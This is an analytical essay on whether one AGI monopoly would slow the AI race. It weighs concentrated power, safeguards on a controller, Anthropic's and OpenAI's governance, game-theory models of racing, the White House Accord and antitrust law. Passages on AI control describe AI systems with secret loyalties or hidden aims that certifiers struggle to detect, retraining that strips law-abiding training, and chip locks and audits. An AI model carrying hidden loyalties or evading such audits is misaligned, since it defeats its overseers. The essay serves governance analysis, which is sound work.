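### Decisions that are hard to reverse

Developers already decide what their models refuse to do, whose instructions come first and how they answer moral questions. Customers who dislike one company's choices can use another's model, but a worldwide controller would make these choices for everyone.

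Bad choices by powerful people have usually been temporary because rulers die, officials with new ideas replace old ones, and people can point to a country that does things better. AI could weaken all three checks. A controller could have each model train the next to keep the same values, and use AI to help choose human successors who share those values. An authority that had fixed the world's moral rules in 1800 would probably have allowed slavery and denied women the vote, and people today may be making equally serious mistakes. Forethought worries that concentrated power would leave fewer people able to influence the future and explore different ways of living.

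A race could also lock in one group's values if the winner gained lasting control, and the winner would have chosen those values in a hurry. A monopoly could in theory delay the largest decisions until more people could take part in them. This would depend on its own restraint, because nobody could stop it from making those decisions alone.

### Would several companies spread power much more?

Forethought's researchers think merging Western AGI projects is "probably net bad", mainly because of these dangers of concentrated power. They also expect a merger to intensify the race with China, and think that regulation could control much of the racing between Western companies. They expect that several separate projects could achieve good enough security. They are very uncertain about all this, and say that nobody should be confident a merger would be good.

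Their estimate of the chance of a misalignment catastrophe also matters. They put it below 10%, lower than many people who work on the problem. As an invented example, suppose a merger would cut that chance by a quarter but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of a misalignment catastrophe is 8%, the merger removes only two points of risk, so it isn't worth the added five. If the chance is 40%, it removes ten points and is worth it. So people who agree about a merger's effects could still disagree about whether it is worthwhile if they estimate the misalignment risk differently.

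Another reply is that several companies might concentrate power almost as much as one. The three leading developers are all American, so the same president could pressure all of them. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, a company with a slight lead might soon have no real competitors. Forethought accepts that the more power would concentrate anyway, the less difference a merger makes.

Having more companies also puts more people in a position to attempt a coup. Suppose the leader of any company has a 2% chance of trying, and that a monopolist's attempt would succeed 80% of the time. The risk of a successful coup under a monopoly is then 1.6%. With five companies there are five possible plotters, so the risk is lower only if rivals cut the success rate of each attempt below about 16%. Rivals with equally good systems might well do that, but rivals a year behind probably wouldn't, so the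 number of companies matters less than how close their systems are in capability.

Forethought suggests using the law to keep other developers close to the leader. The leader would have to offer outsiders cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It would also have to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts both the amount of calculation and the efficiency of the methods. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and training runs stay the same size, a factor of ten represents about 15 months of progress, or about six weeks if automated research makes progress ten times as fast. Because the rule is defined by effective compute rather than time, it would still limit the gap in capability if progress sped up.

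Forethought thinks a project's design matters more than whether there is one project or several. A supporter of monopoly could accept this and try to design a good monopoly.

### Rules for a controller that could ignore them

A court can make a company obey because the police, and ultimately the army, will enforce its orders. If the controller's systems ran both, a court could no longer make the controller obey. Forethought had seen no plan for a single project whose safeguards were nearly strong enough, and asked what would stop such a project from ignoring them "once it has huge amounts of power". The controller's goodwill might be enough, but a safeguard that doesn't rely on goodwill has to deny the controller something it needs and cannot quickly replace.

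#### Competing sellers

The controller could train the basic models and test their safety, then hand them to private companies that would adapt them and compete for customers. Forethought proposes this as a way to protect access while keeping the most dangerous work in one place. Cotra similarly proposes making today's companies sell to anyone whatever model they use internally, so that plotters inside a company would have no better AI than everyone else.

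If the sellers ran the models on the controller's computers, it could quickly cut them off. If they held the weights on their own chips, it couldn't take the models back, so if it broke the rules, its opponents would still have powerful AI. The controller could still keep the next model for itself, though, and if AI was improving fast, the older models might soon be of little use against it. Spreading the weights would also give thieves more places to steal them from. Letting the sellers hold the weights therefore protects people best from the controller, but it gives up much of the security that was a reason for having a single controller.

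#### Limits on what the project may do

Forethought also suggests restricting the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. A legislature could enforce these limits through the budget, because a project with no income of its own would need new funds every year. The threat of withholding funds works only as long as the country could manage without the project. No legislature would cut off the system that defended the country from foreign AI. Control of the budget also does little to restrain a head of government whose party controls the legislature.

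Limits could instead be built into the AI. Cotra wants companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them to do otherwise. If this worked, a plotter's AI soldiers would refuse an illegal order, as the Soviet commandos did. Such training would restrain even a controller stronger than all its inspectors, because the controller would still depend on systems that refused to help it break the law.

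But working out how to train a model this reliably is much of the alignment problem. Whoever holds the weights can also retrain the model, so the protection is only as good as the controls on who may do that. A law-abiding AI would also obey an elected leader who had changed the law first. In a constitutional crisis, the systems might have to decide which of two people was the lawful president.

#### Outside audit

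Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to check their systems for secret loyalties, and governments to oversee the projects more closely. Cotra's proposals also need a third party to verify that companies comply. An auditor who finds something wrong can tell the public, which might be enough in a democracy that still controlled its own army. To stop the controller directly, the auditor would need some power over its machines.

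That power could come from chips that start a large training run only when several parties approve it with cryptographic keys, an idea Belfield describes. If auditors in different countries held the keys, no single government could force them all to cooperate. The controller could try to make chips without these locks, but that would take years if the necessary machines and factories were abroad. The locks would be much less useful against a system the controller had already trained, unless they also covered inference.

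#### Divided authority

A government that depends on AI for its army, police and courts could buy it from several independent suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. If one supplier's systems had a secret loyalty, the others could still resist. A complete monopoly would rule this out. The nearest substitute would be several teams within the project, each training its own system from scratch for a different branch of government. That would be expensive, and the teams would still have the same boss. If they saved money by adapting the same basic model, their systems might all inherit the same secret loyalty.

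Authority over the project could also be divided, for example by giving one body control of the computers and another control of the models. Either could then stop work by refusing to cooperate, as long as the other could not seize its share or persuade it to go along.

#### Votes for other countries

An international project would divide authority between governments. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses the example of Intelsat, which governments founded in the 1960s to own and run a global system of communications satellites. It argues that Intelsat is a useful addition to the usual comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because AGI will probably have mostly commercial uses, as satellites did.

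Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* bases a plan on this example, in which a small group of democracies would found a project with a monopoly on AGI development, either by law or in practice. It says the project should also make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship and, where possible, avoid settling major questions permanently. Members' votes would depend on how much they invested. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any decision that needed a simple majority. For decisions that needed two thirds, it would have to persuade members with about another 15%.

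Intelsat's history suggests that a dominant member might accept less control. The United States began in 1964 with about 61% of the votes, but the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped each member at 40%. Other countries had influence because the Americans needed their ground stations and telephone networks to complete international calls. In AI, the Netherlands and Taiwan have comparable influence through the machines and factories that make advanced chips. That influence would last until the project had all the chips it needed or could make its own.

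Intelsat's history also shows how such a monopoly can end. In 1984 President Reagan decided, over Intelsat's objections, that competing international satellite systems were in the American national interest. Intelsat had no way to compel the United States, its most powerful member. Its members also had little reason to seize its satellites, because controlling them would not have given anyone power over everyone else.

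The country hosting an AI project's computers would be far more tempted to seize control, and votes alone would not restrain a host willing to ignore the result. Forethought's plan spreads control over the chips and weights among the members. If each member held only part of a model, no country could seize the whole model from storage. But the parts have to be combined whenever the model runs, so members would also need chip locks, or a way to disable the chips, that the host could not quickly remove.

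### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic, though not a monopoly, has tried harder than most companies to build safeguards into its structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes two of these safeguards. The company has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose members have no financial stake in the company, generally chooses and removes a majority of the directors.

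Anthropic's trust controls four of the seven board seats, enough for its directors to dismiss the chief executive if they all agreed. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the existing trustees choose new ones. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, so they can choose the other three directors whatever the public shareholders want. Amazon and Google own large stakes with no general vote.

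#### Who can remove whom

The trust's majority is less secure than it seems. A board committee can reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats and let employees decide, 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without accusing them of misconduct. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. If employees sided with management, the trust could be sure of only three seats.

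One of the trust's seats was also empty at the time of the filing, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the chief executive broke any tie on the board under the charter in force a few weeks earlier. Under that charter, one empty seat was enough to turn the trust's majority into a tie that the chief executive, whom the trust might most need to overrule, would decide.

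#### Who can change the rules

The special share held by Anthropic's founders disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of them in their holding company, while the trust's share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders leave, and regards it as a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety.

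Outsiders have little power to enforce the arrangement. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that shareholders can sue over a breach of the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the case. Anthropic is worth roughly $1.5 trillion and about a third of its shares carry no general vote, so 10% of the rest would cost about $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement, but they are the parties it is supposed to restrain.

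#### Who can stop a release

Most decisions about dangerous models don't go to the trust. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to go ahead. They need approval from both the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other companies' AI already poses. A monopolist could hardly make that argument without other frontier developers, so under the same policy, the one rule that requires the trust's approval would no longer apply.

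Sharma suggests that boards also check whether they could afford a 90-day delay. Anthropic probably could, since Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due within a year, or roughly $17 billion every 90 days, and that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale. It is harder to say who would insist on the delay if the chief executive disagreed. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had found no explicit rule that such decisions go to the board, and called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

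#### When a board used its power

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its clear legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it could not run a company whose staff were threatening to leave. Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, had led to the dismissal.

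OpenAI has since strengthened the rules. Its non-profit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which means that people who help run the business also do much of the oversight.

In a crisis like OpenAI's, employees of a monopoly could not threaten to join a competitor. This would help a board that dismissed a reckless leader keep that leader out, but it would also help a reckless leader who dismissed a careful board. If AI did most of the work, the leader might hardly need the employees.

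The same change could affect Anthropic's structure. Employees decide some disputes over a seat on its board, and the founders need employees' support to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz describes self-improving AI as the core of the company's business plan. If the plan succeeds, Anthropic could need far fewer employees, and those who remained would find it harder to restrain the company by refusing to work.

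## Could the race be slowed without a monopoly?

A monopoly is hard to justify if milder measures would slow the race nearly as well. In Gan's main scenario, a common limit on every developer's speed lowers the risk of catastrophe to 6%, the same risk a lone developer would accept, but somebody has to impose that limit. Developers might also slow down by choice, publish their discoveries or pay a penalty for carelessness, and each of these measures would leave several developers in business.

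### One careful company

Gan calculates what happens when one of three racing developers slows down, to three different degrees, and the other two do whatever suits them best. Before the slowdown, each developer spends half its compute on capability research and the risk is 75%.

| Careful developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one developer is careful | Risk if the same limit binds all three |
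|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Even the most extreme restraint by one careful developer achieves only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. By Gan's formulas, that developer would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of becoming the commercial leader would fall from one in three to about 1%.

The rivals slow down a little because each now has only one serious competitor and a larger share of the prize to lose. But if the prize is worth less than three times a developer's ordinary business, a small act of restraint by one of the three makes the others speed up.

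A promise by all three developers to slow down wouldn't hold by itself either. At the pace set by the common rule, another month of delay reduces the hazard by far less than a racing developer would need to make waiting worthwhile. So each developer would gain by breaking the promise, especially if it could do so in secret.

### Publishing every discovery

Gan finds that developers could reach the common rule's pace without a limit on their speed if they all published their capability findings immediately, so that everyone worked from the same knowledge.

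If the three developers published their research, nobody could get ahead, so there would be no contest for the prize. Publication would also remove the hazard externality. With separate research, a developer that speeds up alone gets the full benefit of finishing sooner but adds only a third of the danger that all three would add by speeding up together. With shared research, its extra effort brings its own finish forward by only a third as much. The ratio of benefit to danger is then the same for one developer as for the whole industry, so each would accept delay on the same terms that a common rule would set.

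In practice, publication falls well short of this. A company that publishes a discovery six months late has a six-month head start, and research it never publishes gives it a private reason to hurry. When a company releases a model's weights, it shares the finished product but usually not the experiments behind it.

Published findings would also reach developers abroad, which Gan leaves out of this model. In Gan's separate work on two countries, slowing the spread of the leader's discoveries let the leader pause for longer. Publishing everything would therefore slow the race inside a country but shrink that country's lead over others. Publishing only safety findings would be less risky, but developers would still compete for the prize.

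### When rivals have reason to hold back

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

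In the model, each firm can develop at any speed from zero to a maximum and change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β.

If the hazard is the same however far ahead the firms get, the outcome depends on how it compares with two cutoffs:

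- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. This cutoff is the extra profit growth that both would enjoy by racing together instead of keeping level with safety research. When the hazard is lower than that, racing pays even for the pair.
- Above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable. This cutoff is the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races on. When the hazard is higher than that, slowing down pays even without company.
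- Between the cutoffs, racing and restraint are both stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

As an invented example, suppose that a year of full-speed progress by one firm alone multiplies its profits by 2.7 and cuts its rival's by 61%, while a year of full-speed progress by both raises each firm's profits by only 5%. Suppose also that safety research moves at half the maximum speed. The cutoffs are then hazards of 2.5% and 50% a year. A hazard of 50% a year means about a 39% chance of disaster within a year. Anywhere between these cutoffs, two firms could keep a safe pace because each knew that cheating would make the other race, but they could just as easily race from the start.

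Firms are more likely to hold back when the danger is greater, when safety research moves faster and when they are more patient. However, restraint also requires that they not already be too far ahead of safety research. A leader far beyond the safe level would have to wait so long for safety research to catch up that it would rather keep racing, even at the risk of disaster. This is a serious qualification to Amodei's proposal, which starts from the view that safety research has fallen behind.

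#### Progress that rivals can't see

The threat to race works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a firm could race in secret and build a lead before its rival noticed.

Fudenberg and Koh give a formula for the longest delay that restraint can survive. In the example above, with a discount rate of 10% a year, a hazard of 3% a year allows a delay of only about seven weeks, 5% allows seven and a half months, and 10% allows 19 months. Above the upper cutoff, restraint can survive any delay. Cheating is therefore most tempting when the danger is real but moderate, which is when firms would most need to know about each other's unreleased models.

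One suggestion is that firms commit to revealing internal progress, perhaps through an evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that could work inside each company. Openness has a drawback late in a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a developer has time to be careful if it can see that its rival is far from finishing, but may deploy an unsafe system first if it can see that the rival is about to finish.

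### Would the other company really stop?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and examines why two firms might fail to stop even when both want to.

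In this model, firms can't restart once they have stopped, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race usually ends at a definite point. That point is never earlier than where a monopolist would stop, and it can be much later. In one example with moderately strong competition, the model's formulas imply that two rivals take the technology about 1.8 times as far as a monopolist would. In other examples the two points are the same, so a monopoly would bring no benefit.

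If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, each would prefer the other to stop first. The firm that stops loses ground while its rival continues, and the danger remains in the meantime. If the delay is very long, both may race forever.

The problem is worse if each firm suspects that the other would never stop, whatever happened. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm "crazy" and one that would respond to a rival's stop "rational", but a firm might also refuse to stop because it sincerely thought the danger was hype. The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational. They plot a case in which the hazard is 100% per unit of time, here taken as a year, and a firm takes two years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. Their formulas then give three ranges:

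| Chance each firm gives that its rival is rational | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both always race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Both may stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows |

If each firm thought its rival equally likely to be rational or crazy, two rational firms would race forever at most 4% of the time. These thresholds are low because the danger in the example is so extreme that even a small chance of ending it is worth a sacrifice. If the danger were smaller, firms would need more trust before they stopped racing.

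Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can raise the risk of disaster before lowering it. If each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational, both might stop together when news takes more than about 28 months. When news takes between 7 and 28 months, they always race until disaster, because each firm loses little by waiting to see whether the other has stopped, so neither stops. With even faster news, it can be worth stopping first, because a rational rival will soon follow.

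### Making a careless developer pay

A penalty for carelessness would reduce the reward for racing without requiring companies to trust each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why fear of catastrophe may not be enough by itself to slow the race.

Suppose, in an invented example, that AGI is worth 100 to whichever of two developers deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying it costs 10, it has an even chance of being safe, and each developer would lose 200 in a catastrophe. The first to deploy expects 50 − 100 − 10 = −60. A developer that lets its rival go first expects −100, so it would rather deploy. If each would lose 2,000 instead, the figures would be −960 and −1,000, and going first would still be better by 40. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision because both developers suffer it whoever causes it.

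This conclusion depends on each developer being sure that its rival will deploy. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, greater danger does encourage restraint, because firms can respond to each other over time and a rival may slow down too.

Fear of catastrophe can even make a developer hurry. Suppose it thinks its own AGI would have a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. Deploying first then seems to lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth 20 units if a catastrophe would do 200 units of harm, and 200 units if it would do 2,000. So if developers each trust themselves more than their rivals, those that fear catastrophe most may hurry the most.

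A penalty that falls only on the developer that deployed an unsafe system does not cancel out. In the first example, any penalty above 80 would make waiting the better choice. A larger prize would need a larger penalty, such as 280 for a prize of 300. In general, a penalty of twice one developer's loss from the catastrophe, or 400 here, stops either developer from deploying unless the two together would gain from it. No company could pay twice the loss from human extinction, but the example suggests that a much smaller penalty could work if the prize were modest.

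Because nobody could collect a penalty after human extinction, the paper proposes that developers pay a large deposit before they deploy an AI system. They would lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. The deposit would deter unsafe deployment only as far as certifiers could recognize unsafe systems, and hidden aims are hard to detect. A developer that expected to dominate the world might also consider the deposit worth losing. Liability is probably more useful against disasters that people would survive, such as a failure of the power grid, because the damages would be finite and a court would still exist.

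Sharing the prize would directly reduce the attraction of winning. Under the paper's formula, the losing developer in the first example would have to receive about 48% of the prize. Developers could commit to this in advance through a windfall clause, but few companies that expected to win would agree to give away nearly half.

### The White House Accord

The most prominent American agreement on AI safety so far is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company promises four layers of oversight:

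1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, in areas such as hacking and biological or chemical threats.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator examines them from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The companies also promise to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord has no legal force, as Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, and sets no penalties. Its text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported the White House was considering.

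The Accord also sets no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each developer still gains as much from getting ahead as before, so in Gan's model the Accord does not slow the race.

Audits could still make the race less dangerous. If they led every developer to devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, the racing developers in Gan's model would respond by moving even faster, but the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. That is a slightly bigger improvement than one developer could achieve by slowing almost to a stop. Under a common rule, the same share of compute for safety would bring the risk down to 4%. The Accord doesn't require companies to devote that much, and the model doesn't measure how well auditors do their work.

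The outside auditors could also tell competitors how far each company had progressed, which would make mutual restraint easier. But the Accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so competitors might learn nothing from the audits. The Accord also does not cover Moonshot or any other Chinese developer.

### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down on its own, but if several agree to slow down, a court might find that they have broken the law, even if safety is their real motive.

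Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On September 18, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

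Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting. Shared safety tests therefore have a better chance in court than an agreement on prices. An agreement to do less research is harder to classify, because it could protect the public or simply deprive customers of better products.

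Regulators have good reason to suspect companies that agree to innovate less. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the country's largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Those agreements made cars dirtier, whereas an AI slowdown is supposed to make the product safer. A general antitrust exemption for companies that coordinate their research could permit both harmful agreements and ones that improve safety.

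A law that limited how fast every company could develop AI would mostly avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. American law also generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a limit.

#### Shelter for the companies already ahead

Some critics think AI companies want a slowdown for commercial reasons. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that the companies are trapped in ruinous competition. Customers can switch chatbots with a click, so a company that stops improving its models soon loses them. Agreeing not to compete would solve this, but it would be illegal and would leave the companies exposed to cheap Chinese models. Doctorow suspects that frightening talk of superintelligence could persuade the government to allow such an agreement and protect them from Chinese competition. *Cooperating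 Against Catastrophe* notes that the investor Ben Horowitz has also warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms.

Gan's model gives this suspicion some support. The common rule sets the pace that is best for the developers as a group, so a profit-seeking cartel would choose the same pace if it took into account the danger to its own business. A slowdown alone therefore wouldn't show whether an agreement was a cartel or a safety measure. Holding everyone to the same pace also keeps the leaders ahead.

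The danger may be real even if companies have a commercial motive for an agreement. A chemical company may welcome a ban that hurts its competitors, and the chemical may still be poisonous. The terms of an agreement are better evidence of its purpose than its members' speeches. If it limits only dangerous research, leaves prices alone and lets newcomers compete under the same rules, it will protect the leading companies much less than a freeze on new entrants would.

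### Monopoly compared with the alternatives

The four main approaches differ in how much they reduce the incentive to race, who enforces them, how much power they concentrate, and what happens when someone makes a mistake.

| Approach | Incentive to race | Enforcement | Concentration of power | If the decision-maker errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Disappears wherever the monopoly reaches | The controller has to keep out every outsider | Highest, because one body owns all the frontier systems | Everyone shares the mistake, and few outsiders can detect it |
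| Common rule | Still there, but the rule prevents developers from acting on it | Inspectors have to check every developer and keep out newcomers who ignore the rule | The regulator can stop developers but owns no frontier system | Everyone shares the mistake, but several developers have the skill to detect it |
| Voluntary restraint | Remains, unless the danger is high and rivals can watch each other | Companies have only their reputations and the threat to race | Nobody gains new powers, though the leaders may keep their lead | One developer that underestimates the danger can endanger everyone |
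| Liability | Falls, but the prize remains | Someone has to certify systems and hold deposits | The certifier gains some power, and rich companies can afford deposits more easily | Too small a penalty leaves the race going, and too large a one delays useful systems |

A common rule comes closest to providing a monopoly's benefit while concentrating less power. Even a regulator that mistakenly allowed developers to spend 10% of their compute on capability research, over a hundred times the ideal amount in Gan's model, would reduce the risk from 75% to 52%. In the main version of the model, a monopolist that made the same mistake would also face a 52% risk. But under a common rule, researchers at several companies could examine their own systems and warn that the limit was too loose. Their employers might prefer them to argue that it was too tight, so the regulator would still need experts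 of its own.

The common rule's main weakness is enforcement. A developer that secretly broke the rule could become the market leader, so inspectors would have to watch capable organisations with a strong motive to deceive them. A monopolist's own teams would gain much less by disobeying, because they couldn't take the market for themselves. A rule that covered only one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to race, as a national monopoly would.

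The milder measures are easier to start, and some support each other. A government can't enforce a speed limit or a deposit scheme without reliable audits, which the Accord could help develop. Liability gives companies a reason to cooperate with auditors. A company also has less reason to break a rule if it can see that its competitors are obeying it.

### Is strict regulation a monopoly by another name?

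Some supporters of centralisation think this comparison is unfair to monopoly. They argue that rules strict enough to prevent a catastrophe would require a central body to decide who may train which models, when and how. In their view, that body would control AI development even if it didn't employ the researchers.

A common worldwide rule would need nearly the same inspections as a worldwide monopoly, so people who object to a monopoly because it would monitor everyone's chips should object to a strict worldwide rule for the same reason.

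A monopolist would have the only frontier model, and could use it to run an army or break into an opponent's computers. A regulator could stop a company from training a model, but would have no frontier model of its own. To seize power, it would need help from at least one developer, and the others could use their own models to resist.

A regulator could still come to resemble a monopolist. If it demanded copies of every company's weights for testing, it would possess all the frontier models. If it approved each training run separately, it could favour companies loyal to the government. A fixed limit on everyone's research would leave less room for favouritism, but it wouldn't let the regulator respond when one company discovered something unexpectedly dangerous.

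The AI Futures Project proposes a more flexible system, which Gan uses to calibrate the model. Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the government would set the maximum. The project guesses that this would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Much would depend on the assessors' judgement, so the government would need to keep them independent of the companies and of its own ministers. It could also let companies appeal to a court, and it could have inspectors test models on the developers' own computers so that no regulator held the weights.
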